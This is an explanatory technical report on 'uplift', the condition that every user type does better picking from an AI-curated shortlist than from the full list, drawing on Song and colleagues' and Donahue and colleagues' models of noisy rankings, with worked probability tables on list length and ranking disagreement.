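# Uplift in AI assistance: when every user does better with the system than alone

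## What uplift means and the model in which it is defined

Many AI systems help people choose without making the choice for them. A film service shows a few dozen titles out of thousands, and a chatbot writes several versions of an email. Such a system achieves uplift when every type of user does better in expectation with it than they would choosing alone. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* by Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) introduced this meaning of the word in a theoretical study of an algorithm that shortens a list and an error-prone person who picks from what remains.

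Song and colleagues begin with a driver, Alice, who asks Google Maps for directions. Three routes lead to her destination, and only route 1 has any value to her. Her true order of preference is route 1, then 2, then 3, but her information is imperfect, and 10% of the time she ranks route 2 above route 1. On her own, she therefore picks her best route 90% of the time. If the application shows her only routes 1 and 3, she cannot make her only mistake, so she picks route 1 every time.

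In the conference version of the paper, Song and colleagues have the application rank route 1 first, then route 3, then route 2. This differs from Alice's ranking only in the order of the two routes she does not want. The difference helps her, because an application with exactly her ranking would have shown her routes 1 and 2, and she would have kept choosing wrongly one time in ten.

### Items, types and rankings

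The general model has a list of m items, such as routes, films or possible answers to a question. The algorithm shows the user k of them, and the user picks one. Song and colleagues call this curation. The model is about the cases between k = m, where the user is in effect choosing alone from the full list, and k = 1, where the algorithm has made the decision.

The users come in n types, and type i makes up a share p_i of the population. Users of the same type have the same true ranking, which is the order in which they really value the items. Type i gets value v_{i,j} from its j-th best item, so the utility u_i(x) of an item x depends on x's place in that ranking. Some items may be worth nothing to a given user. In the simplest version, the top-item case, each user values only one item, as Alice does. That version suits searches for a single best thing, such as the right candidate for a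 job.

The algorithm also has a true ranking, which is the order its designers built it to produce. Misalignment is a difference between two true rankings, either a user's and the algorithm's or those of two users. If Alice likes horror films and Bob likes comedies, they are misaligned with each other, so a single recommender must be misaligned with at least one of them. Perfect personalisation would avoid this by giving each of them a separate algorithm. Song and colleagues study the more ordinary situation, in which one algorithm serves everybody and has no information about each user's type.

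Error is distinct from misalignment. Alice may know that she likes horror and still pick the wrong horror film for tonight. The model therefore has both the user and the algorithm act on noisy rankings, which are error-prone versions of their true ones. The algorithm draws a noisy ranking from a distribution centred on its true ranking and shows the user the first k items. The user draws her own noisy ranking of all m items and picks the shown item that ranks highest in it. There is only one round, and she cannot ask for more options or reject the list.

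In this model, designers can adjust the algorithm's true ranking and how noisy it is. Changing the ranking corresponds to changing what they train the algorithm to do. For a generative model, changing the noise corresponds to changing the temperature, the setting that governs how random its output is. A noiseless algorithm, such as Google Maps in Alice's story, always shows the same set.

All of this assumes that people make mistakes about their own preferences. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes failed to pick their favourites from sets of films or menu items, and they think the assumption is natural for low-stakes matters such as recommendations, code or everyday emails. They accept that political opinions are different, since people mostly know which opinion is theirs. Much research on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI that serves people with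 conflicting values, takes users' reported preferences at face value, so a curator in such a model would have no mistakes to prevent.

### How the model generates mistakes

To say how likely each mistake is, Song and colleagues mostly use the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. It has two ingredients: a true ranking π* and an accuracy φ. The probability of drawing a particular ranking π is

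P(π) = exp(−φ · d(π*, π)) / Z

where d(π*, π), the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of items that stand in the wrong order in π, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra pair out of order multiplies the probability by exp(−φ). At φ = 0 that factor is 1, every ranking is equally likely and the user is choosing at random. As φ grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the true ranking.

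With three items there are six possible rankings. Suppose the true ranking is 1, 2, 3 and φ = 1. The weights are then powers of exp(−1) ≈ 0.368, and they sum to Z = 2.056. Dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities.

| Ranking drawn | Pairs out of order | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 48.6% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
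| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% |

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023), whose model Song and colleagues extend, also gives a 48% chance of a fully correct ranking in this case. A user choosing alone only needs her favourite to be in first place, which happens in 66.5% of cases (the sum of the first two rows). She picks item 2 in 24.5% of cases and item 3 in 9.0%.

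In the route example, Alice makes only one kind of mistake. Under the more realistic Mallows model, every ranking has some chance of occurring, so no list of two or more routes can guarantee that she picks the best one. A driver with an accuracy of about 2.29 would match Alice's 90% success rate when choosing alone. The formula gives a success rate of about 98% when that driver is shown only routes 1 and 3.

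The Plackett-Luce model, the main alternative, builds a ranking from the top down. An item of value v comes first with probability proportional to exp(v/β), and each later place is filled by the same rule from the items left. The chance of a mistake depends on how far apart the items are in value, and it rises with β (Song and colleagues state the reverse beneath their formula, apparently by a slip).

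The paper's most basic results about a single user do not depend on either formula. They assume only that reversing a correctly ordered pair always makes a ranking less likely, and that the probabilities do not depend on the items' names. Both models meet these conditions. For whole populations, Song and colleagues assume Mallows rankings for both the users and the system.

### The definition, part by part

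A system achieves uplift if

E[u_i(with system)] > E[u_i(alone)] for every type i.

The left side is the expected utility of a type-i user who picks from the shown set. The right side is the unaided baseline, the expected utility of the same user picking from the full list. Both sides average over the user's random draws, and the left side also averages over the algorithm's.

A small case with two types of driver and three routes shows how to check the condition. Alice's type values only route 1 and has the true ranking 1, 2, 3. Bob's type values only route 2 and has the true ranking 2, 1, 3. The algorithm has the true ranking 1, 3, 2 and shows two routes. Alice, Bob and the algorithm all have an accuracy of 1. If the right route is worth 1 and the others 0, a driver's expected utility is the probability of ending up on the right route. Without the algorithm, that probability is 66.5% for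 both drivers.

With the system, the algorithm drops one route, which is route 2 with probability 0.665, route 3 with probability 0.245 and route 1 with probability 0.090. Alice ranks route 1 above route 3 with probability 0.844 and above route 2 with probability 0.731. Her chance of success is therefore 0.665 × 0.844 + 0.245 × 0.731, or 74.0%. Bob can succeed only when route 2 stays on the list, and the same sum for him is 0.245 × 0.731 + 0.090 × 0.844, or 25.5%. The system does not achieve uplift, because Alice gains about 7.5 percentage points but Bob loses 41.

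A system that doesn't make Bobs better off fails the uplift condition even if Bobs are one driver in a thousand, because the condition doesn't depend on the population shares p_i. Uplift differs in this respect from average welfare, a rival goal that weights each type's expected utility by its share. However, uplift guarantees a gain only for each type, and the model treats everyone of one type as identical. If the people a designer groups under one type in fact differ, the type's gain is only an average, and some of them may do worse with the system than alone.

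The comparison is in expectation, so a user who gains overall can still lose on a given day. Suppose Alice has the same noisy ranking of routes with and without the algorithm. On 6% of trips, she would have found route 1 by herself, but the algorithm drops it. On 13.5% of trips, the shorter list prevents a mistake, so her net gain is 7.5% of trips. Uplift does not rule out the 6% of losses, which may matter a good deal where a single bad choice does serious harm, unless the utilities already reflect that harm.

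The inequality is also strict, so a system that shows the full list fails because it changes nothing. A user who never errs cannot gain, because she already gets the value of her favourite item unaided and no list can beat that. One such type in the population makes uplift impossible. Each type's gain can be arbitrarily small, though, so a system that raises one type's success rate by thirty points and another's by a tenth of a point achieves uplift.

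Each type's result is compared only with its own baseline, so nobody has to decide whether Alice's satisfaction is worth more than Bob's. Multiplying all of Bob's values by ten wouldn't change whether uplift holds, because both sides of his inequality would grow by the same factor.

### Complementarity, augmentation and Pareto improvement

The word "uplift" has other uses. Marketing analysts apply it to models that predict how much an advertisement will change an individual customer's behaviour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in AI safety it often means the help that AI gives to people trying to cause harm, such as makers of biological or chemical weapons. Standards similar to uplift in this report's sense have different names.

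Complementarity is the best known of them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call a human-AI team complementary if it outperforms both the human and the AI acting alone. They chose this definition because many studies had reported that AI explanations improved people's decisions without testing whether the AI would have done as well alone. In one experiment they tabulate, participants sorting genuine from deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so removing the people would have improved accuracy.

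That experiment fails complementarity, but it could pass a test of uplift, because uplift ignores how well the AI does alone. Song and colleagues leave this out because the best route or film depends on who is asking, unlike whether a review is deceptive. In the opening example, Google Maps acting alone would take route 1, which scores 100% for Alice. The team also scores 100%, so it is not complementary, even though Alice does ten points better than she would alone. For a driver who wants route 2, the same algorithm acting alone scores zero, so there is no single "AI alone" score that a team could be required to beat.

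Neither uplift nor complementarity implies the other. Complementarity requires the team to beat both the human alone and the AI alone, while uplift requires it to beat only the human. But uplift must hold for every type of user, and a team whose overall accuracy beats both the average human and the AI may still make some group of users worse off. Donahue and colleagues could use complementarity in a very similar curation model because all users in their model are looking for the same best item.

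Human augmentation sounds closer to uplift. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines it as a human-AI combination performing better than the human alone, which is also the baseline for uplift. Across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, the combinations performed better than people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of experiments with generative AI, found the same pattern in 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The combinations gained 0.53 over humans alone, and in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they fell short of the better of the two by 0.35.

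These results are encouraging for augmentation, but they do not establish uplift. Each effect size is an average over the participants in an experiment, and the pooled figure averages those averages, so a positive result is compatible with a minority of participants doing worse. The augmentation results also vary widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Because this variation is between experiments, not users, it does not prove that any particular group did worse. Some of their comparisons, which they describe as exploratory, hint that the benefit depends on the user. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, and combinations beat unaided humans by a wide margin when the AI performed better alone, but not when the human did. The experiments also scored people on measures that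 the researchers chose, such as speed or accuracy, whereas uplift is measured by each user's own values.

The Pareto improvement, an older idea from economics, is closer to uplift. It is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Uplift is stricter because everybody must gain compared with having no system. It is also defined over types rather than individuals, and the gains are expected ones. A system that helps Alice and leaves Bob exactly where he was would be an ordinary Pareto improvement, but not uplift.

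Uplift is different from Pareto efficiency, the condition in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A system can achieve uplift even if another system would serve every type of user better. A system can also be Pareto efficient without achieving uplift. For example, if Alice's favourite is always on the list and Bob's never is, it may be impossible to help Bob except at Alice's expense, but Bob is still worse off than he was without the system. Uplift only compares having a system with not having it, so it can't be used to choose among systems that all achieve uplift.

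### What the model takes for granted

Song and colleagues assume that all users are equally picky: their favourites may differ, but everyone gets the same value from a first choice, the same from a second choice and so on. They made the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and say that it is probably false. The overall scale of a user's values doesn't affect whether she gets uplift, as the inequality shows, but the relative gaps between those values can. If a list omits her favourite film, a user who would be happy with any of five films loses little, while a user with the same true ranking who wants only the first film loses everything. The same list could therefore help the easygoing user and harm the selective one.

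The set of items shown to the user has no order in the model, so she is indifferent to whether an item appears at the top or bottom of the screen. Song and colleagues concede that this is almost certainly untrue of real people. They also assume that the user's errors are independent of the algorithm's. She forms her noisy ranking as if she had never seen the algorithm's, so she does not anchor on the displayed order. Independence also rules out shared mistakes that come from relying on the same bad source. The calculation for Alice and Bob used this independence to multiply the chance of a given list by the chance of a given choice from it.

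Designers in the model also know every type's true ranking and its share of the users, but not which type is using the system at a given moment. In practice they would have to learn the rankings and shares from behaviour, which is full of the same mistakes the system is meant to prevent. A wrong estimate of the shares would not affect whether a given system achieves uplift, but overlooking a type would, because designers cannot check the inequality for a group they do not know about.

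The model also assumes, though Song and colleagues do not list this, that a user without help forms a noisy ranking of the entire list, with the same accuracy whatever its length. Under the Mallows formula, length then hardly matters. A user with an accuracy of 1 picks her favourite 66.5% of the time from three items and 63.2% of the time from ten thousand. Length matters more in real catalogues. Donahue and colleagues motivate curation partly by the limited number of items a person can consider, and Song and colleagues themselves expect a diner to have poor odds of finding sushi she likes on a menu of more than a hundred options. For long lists, the model therefore probably overestimates how well people do alone and underestimates how much a good shortlist helps them.

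## How a shorter list helps a person who makes mistakes

A shortlist can help an error-prone user by removing wrong options that she might have picked, but it can also hurt her by removing the right one. Whether she gains overall is easiest to work out for a single user in the top-item case, where only the probability that she ends up with her favourite matters.

### The two conditions for success

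For the user to succeed, the algorithm has to put her favourite on the list, and she has to pick it from the list. Therefore

P(success) = P(favourite is on the list) × P(she picks it, given that it is on the list)

This is the multiplication rule for probabilities, so it holds whether or not the user's errors are independent of the algorithm's. Independence only makes the second factor easier to calculate. The user has some chance of picking her favourite from each list that contains it. The second factor is the average of these chances, weighted by how often the algorithm shows each list.

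The system achieves uplift for her if the probability that the shortlist includes her favourite, multiplied by the probability that she then picks it, is greater than her unaided baseline. Suppose she finds her favourite 60% of the time on the full list and 80% of the time on a shortlist that includes it. She gains only if the algorithm includes it more than 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

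In this model, the second factor is never lower than the baseline, because removing an item never lowers the chance that the user picks any given remaining item. Her noisy ranking does not depend on what is on the list, so a film she ranks first out of ten is still first after one of the other nine is removed, and a film she ranks second moves up to first if the film above it is removed. Shortening the list can therefore turn a success into a failure only by removing the favourite.

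Economists call this property regularity. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on how shops should choose their stock, notes that regularity is often considered the weakest form of rational choice, and that ranking-based models satisfy it. The Mallows model is one of these. Real people sometimes violate regularity, and *A Random Attention Model* (2017) offers one explanation. If a person notices only some of the options, adding another can change which of the rest she notices and make her more likely to pick one of them, in which case removing the added option would do harm.

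Some evidence suggests that shorter lists help in practice. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked people to label images in multiple-choice questions. The options came from an image classifier that was right about 85% of the time by itself, and the questionnaires covered every set of options that the method could produce for each image. On average, people were more likely to give the right label when they had fewer options. This matches what the model predicts for lists that keep the right answer, though an average leaves room for exceptions.

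In the model, the user also has to pick from the list. De Toni, Okati and colleagues defend this restriction in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), arguing that people who may go outside the list do well only if they know when to distrust it. The paper cites a large experiment in which people had this freedom. There were consistently fewer cases in which people found the right label when it was missing from the list than cases in which they chose a wrong label when the right one was on it. This comparison does not settle whether the restriction helps, since people who have to stay on the list can also pick the wrong label.

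### Three items, two of them shown

The example with three items and a user accuracy of 1 shows how the two factors trade off. Like Alice in the example with Bob, this user picks item 1, her favourite, 66.5% of the time when choosing alone. She ranks it above item 2 with probability 0.731 and above item 3 with probability 0.844. The table compares three algorithms that each show two items.

| Algorithm | Favourite on the list | Picked if on the list | Success |
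|---|---|---|---|
| None (full list) | 100% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| User's true ranking, accuracy 1 | 91.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| User's true ranking, noiseless | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Random pair | 66.7% | 78.8% | 52.5% |

An algorithm that has the user's true ranking and is only as accurate as she is still raises her success rate by 2.8 percentage points. On 6.0% of occasions, she would have picked item 1 from the full list, but the algorithm drops it. On 8.8%, she would have picked a wrong item, but the algorithm drops it and she picks item 1 instead.

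The noiseless algorithm always shows items 1 and 2, so the user gets the benefit of a shorter list without the risk that her favourite is left off it. Her remaining errors all come from confusing her two best items.

The random pair gives the user the best chance of picking her favourite, item 1, when it is listed, because the other item is the easily rejected item 3 as often as it is item 2. But she would need to see item 1 on 84.5% of lists to do as well as she does alone, and she sees it on only two thirds of them. Shortening the list is therefore not enough to help her, and this list is much worse than no help.

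### Why two equally error-prone rankers can beat either one

Donahue and colleagues studied a setup in which an algorithm passes its top k items to a person, who picks one. They asked which value of k gives the best chance that the person picks the best item. Their motivating case is a doctor choosing a label for a medical record. The algorithm has learned from a great deal of data, while the doctor has talked to the patient, so they make different mistakes.

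The main theorem concerns a user and an algorithm that have the same true ranking, are equally accurate, and make errors independently. Under the Mallows model, if there are at least three items and the algorithm shows the user exactly two, the user is strictly more likely to pick the best item than either the user or the algorithm would be alone.

The proof compares the joint system with the algorithm acting alone. A good event is a pair of noisy rankings for which the joint system finds the best item and the algorithm alone would have missed it. A bad event is the reverse. For example, suppose item 1 is the best, the algorithm ranks the items 3, 1, 2, and the user ranks them 1, 2, 3. The list contains items 3 and 1. This is a good event because the user picks item 1, whereas the algorithm alone would have picked item 3.

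Swapping items 1 and 3 in both rankings makes the algorithm's ranking 1, 3, 2 and the user's 3, 2, 1. The list still contains items 1 and 3, but the user now picks item 3 when the algorithm alone would have been right, so the swap turns a good event into a bad one.

Donahue and colleagues prove that swapping the best item with the item the algorithm ranked first matches each good event with exactly one bad event, for any list shorter than the full one and any probability distribution. So there are as many good events as bad ones, and the user would add nothing if all rankings were equally likely. The joint system can do better only if the good events are more probable.

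Because the list has only two items, the algorithm must have ranked the best item second in a good event, so the swap corrects exactly one pair in its ranking. That makes the algorithm's ranking more probable by a factor of exp(φ). The same swap puts at least one more pair out of order in the user's ranking, which makes that ranking less probable by a factor of at least exp(φ). Because the algorithm and the user are equally accurate, a bad event is never more probable than its matching good event.

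Some good events are much more likely than their bad counterparts. In the example, the swap puts three more pairs out of order in the user's ranking and one fewer in the algorithm's, so at φ = 1 the good event is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the bad one. Over all pairs of rankings for three items, good events have a total probability of 18.64% and bad events 15.87%. The difference of 2.77 percentage points is the gain in the table.

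The argument uses little of the Mallows formula. Donahue and colleagues point out that the argument works for any distribution under which the swap never makes a pair of rankings more probable.

### Where the gain comes from

Song and colleagues later extended the result to every list length strictly between 1 and m. For the top-item case, their proof amounts to bounding the two factors. Write

s_k = 1 + exp(−φ) + exp(−2φ) + … + exp(−(k−1)φ)

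Under the Mallows model, an algorithm with the user's true ranking and accuracy includes her favourite among its first k items with probability s_k / s_m. A user who has k items in front of her, including her favourite, picks it with probability at least 1 / s_k. Her chance of success is therefore at least

(s_k / s_m) × (1 / s_k) = 1 / s_m

which is exactly her baseline.

She gets her favourite with probability 1 / s_m both when k = 1 and when k = m. With k = 1, the algorithm picks the only item on the list, and she cannot correct it. With k = m, her favourite is certainly on the list, but so are all the rivals she could confuse it with. In both cases only one ranker has any influence, so neither can correct the other's mistakes.

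Between these endpoints, any gain has to come from lists on which the user does better than 1 / s_k. She does exactly that well when the list consists of her true top k items. She does better when the algorithm replaces a close rival with something she likes less, which makes her favourite easier to recognise.

The three-item example confirms this. If she found every list as hard as the one with items 1 and 2, her success rate would be 0.910 × 0.731 = 0.665, and the algorithm would not help her. The whole gain comes from the 24.5% of cases where the algorithm mistakenly drops item 2 and she only has to tell item 1 from item 3.

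The shorter list helps only if the user and the algorithm make different errors. If they always drew the same noisy ranking, the user's first choice would always be on the list, and she would pick it just as she would have alone. The gain also disappears if she uses the algorithm's ranking as her starting point. Donahue and colleagues prove that the joint system then does worse than the algorithm alone.

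### When one of them is more accurate

For three items and a list of two, Donahue and colleagues work out exactly what happens when the accuracies differ. With φ_a for the algorithm and φ_h for the human, the system does better than the user alone if

exp(φ_a + φ_h) + exp(2φ_a) > exp(φ_h) + exp(2φ_h)

For a user with an accuracy of 1, this holds whenever the algorithm's accuracy is above about 0.74. An algorithm at that threshold would pick the right item 59% of the time by itself, compared with her 66.5%, so she can gain from an assistant that is worse at the task than she is. More generally, Donahue and colleagues show that a more accurate user gains as long as φ_a is at least φ_h / 1.3 and no more than 0.3 below φ_h.

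Their goal is complementarity, so they also ask when the joint system beats the algorithm alone. When the algorithm is more accurate than the user, this happens in a much narrower range. They prove that the joint system does better when the user's accuracy is at most 1 and the algorithm is up to 10% more accurate (the lemma says 1%, but the proof covers 10%). When the user's accuracy is at least 1, an algorithm whose accuracy is higher by 0.15 or more does better alone.

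Uplift has no such upper limit here. An algorithm with an accuracy of 3 would be right 95.0% of the time alone. If it shows two items to a user with an accuracy of 1, the two together succeed 73.5% of the time. The system isn't complementary, but the user still gains 7 percentage points. She would gain far more if the algorithm chose for her, provided it shares her true ranking.

Donahue and colleagues also find that the joint system performs better when the user, rather than the algorithm, is the more accurate of the two (the proof shows that the inequality in their lemma is printed backwards). They explain this by diminishing returns. Once the algorithm's list almost always includes the best item, making the algorithm more accurate helps little, while the user's accuracy directly affects the final pick.

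Suppose one party has an accuracy of 1 and the other 0.5. Their joint success rate is 63.0% if the user is the more accurate one and 58.5% if the algorithm is. The first pairing has the higher joint rate but no uplift, because the user would succeed 66.5% of the time alone. In the second, the user improves from 50.6% alone to 58.5%. A designer who compared only the joint rates would miss that the more successful pairing leaves its user worse off.

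Donahue and colleagues used simulations with random utility models to test whether these results depend on the Mallows formula. In such a model, each ranker estimates every item's value with some random error and sorts the items by those estimates, so mistakes are more common between items of similar value. The simulations used normally distributed errors, ten items and a list of two. When the user and the algorithm were equally accurate, the joint system beat both at every plotted level of error. The range in which it beat both was again wider when the user was more accurate than the algorithm. This evidence is numerical, not a proof, but it covers more items than the three-item results.

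### How long the list should be

With more items, there are more values of k to choose from. Each entry in the next table is the probability that a user ends up with her favourite of five items, calculated with the Mallows formulas. She has an accuracy of 1 and the same true ranking as the algorithm.

| Algorithm's accuracy | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 (alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
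| 0.5 | 42.9% | 56.2% | 61.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 0.7 | 51.9% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 | 63.6% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 73.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |

The best list gets shorter as the algorithm becomes more accurate. At an accuracy of 0.5, the algorithm leaves her favourite off too often for any shortlist to help, so she should see every option. At 0.7, a list of three is slightly better than any other length, and a list of two would leave her worse off than no help. When the algorithm is as accurate as she is, the best length is two. At an accuracy of 2, the algorithm should choose for her, although every shortlist still gives her uplift.

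The user's accuracy has the opposite effect. A user who chooses at random does best with k = 1, since each further item only gives her another way to go wrong. The full list is best for a user who never makes mistakes, because shortening it can't help her and might remove her favourite.

The gains at equal accuracy are modest. The best list length adds 4.4 points to a baseline of 63.6%, and a list of four adds just over one point. The theorems guarantee the user some gain, which is enough for uplift, but whether the gain is worth having depends on the accuracies and on k.

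A real system can also vary k from case to case. De Toni and colleagues look for the set of labels that maximises the expert's average accuracy in each case, so the length can vary. If an algorithm is reliable on some cases and poor on others, the table suggests that the system should shorten the list sharply only on the reliable ones. Designers would need to know how accurate the algorithm is on each kind of case and how accurate its users are. A designer who overestimated an algorithm of accuracy 0.7 and showed two items instead of three would turn a small gain into a small loss.

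## Which agreement guarantees uplift, and which disagreement helps

An algorithm that shares a user's true ranking can help her because its errors differ from hers. Song and colleagues also study algorithms whose true ranking differs from the user's. Some of these disagreements leave her worse off than no help, while others help her more than full agreement would. The items below are numbered by the user's true ranking, from item 1, her favourite, to item m, her last choice.

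### Moving one item down the algorithm's ranking

Song and colleagues compare two equally accurate algorithms. The first ranks item i above item j, as the user does. The second swaps i and j but is otherwise identical. They prove that the second algorithm makes the user less likely to pick i and more likely to pick any other item, including j.

The proof compares the two algorithms list by list. A list that contains both i and j, or neither, is equally likely under both algorithms, so only lists with exactly one of the two matter. The proof pairs each list that contains i with the same list that has j in its place. The first algorithm shows the version with i more often. The second reverses the two probabilities, so the user sees i less often and j more often. She also ranks any third item on the list first more often, because she is less likely to rank j first by mistake than i.

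The Mallows formulas give the size of the effect. The next table shows how often the user ends up with each of three items when lists have two items and both she and the algorithm have an accuracy of 1.

| Algorithm's true ranking | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full list) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 69.3% | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 74.0% | 13.2% | 12.8% |

Swapping items 2 and 3 in the algorithm's ranking takes 11.3 percentage points away from item 2. Of these, 4.8 go to item 1 and the rest to item 3.

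A swap's effect on the user depends on what the demoted item was worth to her. If i and j are both worthless, the swap takes picks from a worthless item and gives some of them to items she values, so she gains. If i is her favourite, every pick it loses goes to something worth no more and usually less, so she is worse off. Song and colleagues prove this as their main result about a single user.

In the top-item case, the user in the table does better with an algorithm that disagrees with her about items 2 and 3. As in Alice's story, this is because the list usually leaves out item 2, the one she most easily confuses with her favourite.

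### The best and worst rankings for a user with one favourite

By repeating such swaps, Song and colleagues find the best and worst true rankings that an algorithm of a given accuracy can have in the top-item case. The best is

1, m, m − 1, …, 2

with the favourite first and everything else in the reverse of the user's order. The worst is

2, 3, …, m, 1

with the favourite last and everything else in her order. If she has several favourites of equal value and wants nothing else, the best ranking puts all of them first and reverses the rest.

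Three items can be ranked in six ways. The table gives her chance of ending up with item 1 under each ranking, again with lists of two and accuracies of 1. Without help, her chance is 66.5%.

| Algorithm's true ranking | Success | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 74.0% | +7.5 points |
| 1, 2, 3 | 69.3% | +2.8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 62.7% | −3.8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 56.2% | −10.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 27.2% | −39.3 |
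| 2, 3, 1 | 25.5% | −41.0 |

Of the six rankings, only the two that put her favourite first give her uplift. The best is the one Google Maps has in Alice's story. A noiseless algorithm with that ranking always shows items 1 and 3, which raises her success rate to 84.4%. If the algorithm shares her ranking instead, it always shows items 1 and 2, and her success rate is 73.1%.

Disagreement helps more when there are more worthless items to choose from. With five items, lists of two and accuracies of 1, the user succeeds 63.6% of the time alone and 68.0% with an algorithm that shares her ranking. Her success rate is 81.1% with the best algorithm ranking and 3.4% with the worst.

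In the top-item case, full agreement helps the user least of all the rankings that put her favourite first, because helpful swaps can turn her order of the worthless items into any other. A designer who knows her favourite can therefore improve on full agreement without knowing the rest of her ranking. If the designer orders the other four items at random, the user's success rate averages 75.1%.

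Disagreement about the user's favourite item can hurt her, which is why a random pair of items left her so far below her baseline in the earlier example. Song and colleagues suggest that users might sometimes seek out less personalised tools, for example by deleting cookies or browsing in incognito mode. Their results support this only if the less personalised tool still lists the user's favourite, which she can't easily check.

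The swap rule does not settle every comparison between two rankings. For example, no sequence of helpful swaps leads from 3, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 3 or back. She does better with 1, 2, 3 when the algorithm's accuracy is 1, but better with 3, 1, 2 once it exceeds about 1.87, even though that ranking puts a worthless item above her favourite. An algorithm that accurate nearly always includes both of its top two items, so ranking her favourite second barely lowers its chance of being included, and item 3 is easier to reject than item 2.

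### When the lower items are worth something

Most people would get some value from their second choice. In the three-item example, suppose item 1 is worth 1, item 2 is worth v and item 3 is worth nothing. Swapping items 2 and 3 in the algorithm's ranking raises item 1's probability by 4.8 percentage points and lowers item 2's by 11.3. The swap therefore improves on full agreement only if 4.8 > 11.3v, or v is below about 0.42.

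The swapped algorithm still gives her uplift when v is below about 0.67. Between 0.42 and 0.67, it helps her, but less than an algorithm that shares her ranking. Above 0.67, she would do better alone.

For a user of any accuracy φ, the formulas give an exact cut-off. The swap beats full agreement if

v < (1 − q) / (1 + q + q²), where q = exp(−φ)

| User's accuracy | The swap helps if item 2 is worth less than |
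|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% of item 1 |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 90% |

The algorithm's accuracy does not appear in the formula. It affects how often the swap replaces item 2 with item 3 on the user's list, and so how much she gains or loses, but not whether the replacement is good for her.

A noisy user is easier to harm because she gains little from an easy comparison. At an accuracy of 0.1, she picks almost at random from any list of two, so replacing a fairly good item with a worthless one mostly lowers the quality of her choice. An accurate user will nearly always reject the worthless item, which takes the place of a more tempting alternative.

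Song and colleagues give more general conditions for lists of two items from a catalogue of any length. As before, item i is the better of the two swapped items and item j the worse. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so they leave some cases in between uncovered.

| Model of the user's errors | Effect of the swap | What the values must be like | Role of the user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
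| Mallows | Hurts | Her favourite is worth little more than item i, relative to the gap in value between i and j | Easier to satisfy when she is noisy |
| Mallows | Helps | Some item she prefers to both is worth many times as much as item i | She needs a reasonable accuracy, and i and j must be well apart in her ranking |
| Plackett-Luce | Hurts | Her favourite is worth at most 1.27β more than item j | Easier to satisfy when β, the noise in her choices, is large |
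| Plackett-Luce | Helps | Some item she prefers to both is worth many times as much as item i | The gap in value between i and j must be large relative to β |

The first condition, written out, is

v_1 − v_i ≤ (v_i − v_j) × exp(−φ(j − i)) / (1 − exp(−φ(j − i)))

where v_1, v_i and v_j are the values of the three items and φ is the user's accuracy. The published statement has the gap in position, j − i, where this formula has the gap in value, v_i − v_j. The gap in value is what the proof delivers. The published version would also imply that swapping two worthless items can hurt, which contradicts the main theorem.

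The second condition also needs a correction for very noisy users. Suppose three items are worth 7.5, 1 and 0, and the user's accuracy is 0.1. The published condition is met, but swapping items 2 and 3 lowers her expected utility. At that accuracy, the swap helps only if item 1 is worth at least about 29 times as much as item 2. The error comes from a bound in the proof that is too generous when accuracy is low.

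The same condition is very conservative at higher accuracies. Song and colleagues give an example with four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, a user accuracy of 1, and an algorithm that shows two of its top three items. Swapping items 2 and 3 helps in this case. The condition requires item 1 to be worth roughly 20 to 30 times as much as item 2, whereas a factor of 2.4 was enough in the three-item example.

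The 1.27β in the table is the difference in value at which a user who follows the Plackett-Luce model, shown only her favourite and item j, would choose j about 22% of the time. The swap hurts if she would make that mistake at least this often. For three items, the proof also gives a converse, that swapping items 2 and 3 always helps if she would choose item 2 over her favourite less than about 22% of the time.

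### How unequal the values have to be

Song and colleagues simulated settings between the top-item case and the case in which all items are equally good. The algorithm showed the user two of four items, and the value fell by a constant factor from each item to the next. The user and the algorithm both had Mallows rankings with an accuracy of 0.5.

When the items were nearly equal in value, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. As the values became more unequal, full agreement did best at first. Once they were very unequal, every other ranking that put item 1 first did better than full agreement, and the best was 1, 4, 3, 2, which reverses the order of the remaining items.

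Under the Mallows formulas, swapping only items 3 and 4 improves on full agreement once each item is worth less than about 55% of the one above it. The threshold is about 25% for complete reversal and about 16% for swapping only items 2 and 3. A designer who wants to use disagreement should therefore start at the bottom of the user's ranking, where a mistake about her values does the least harm.

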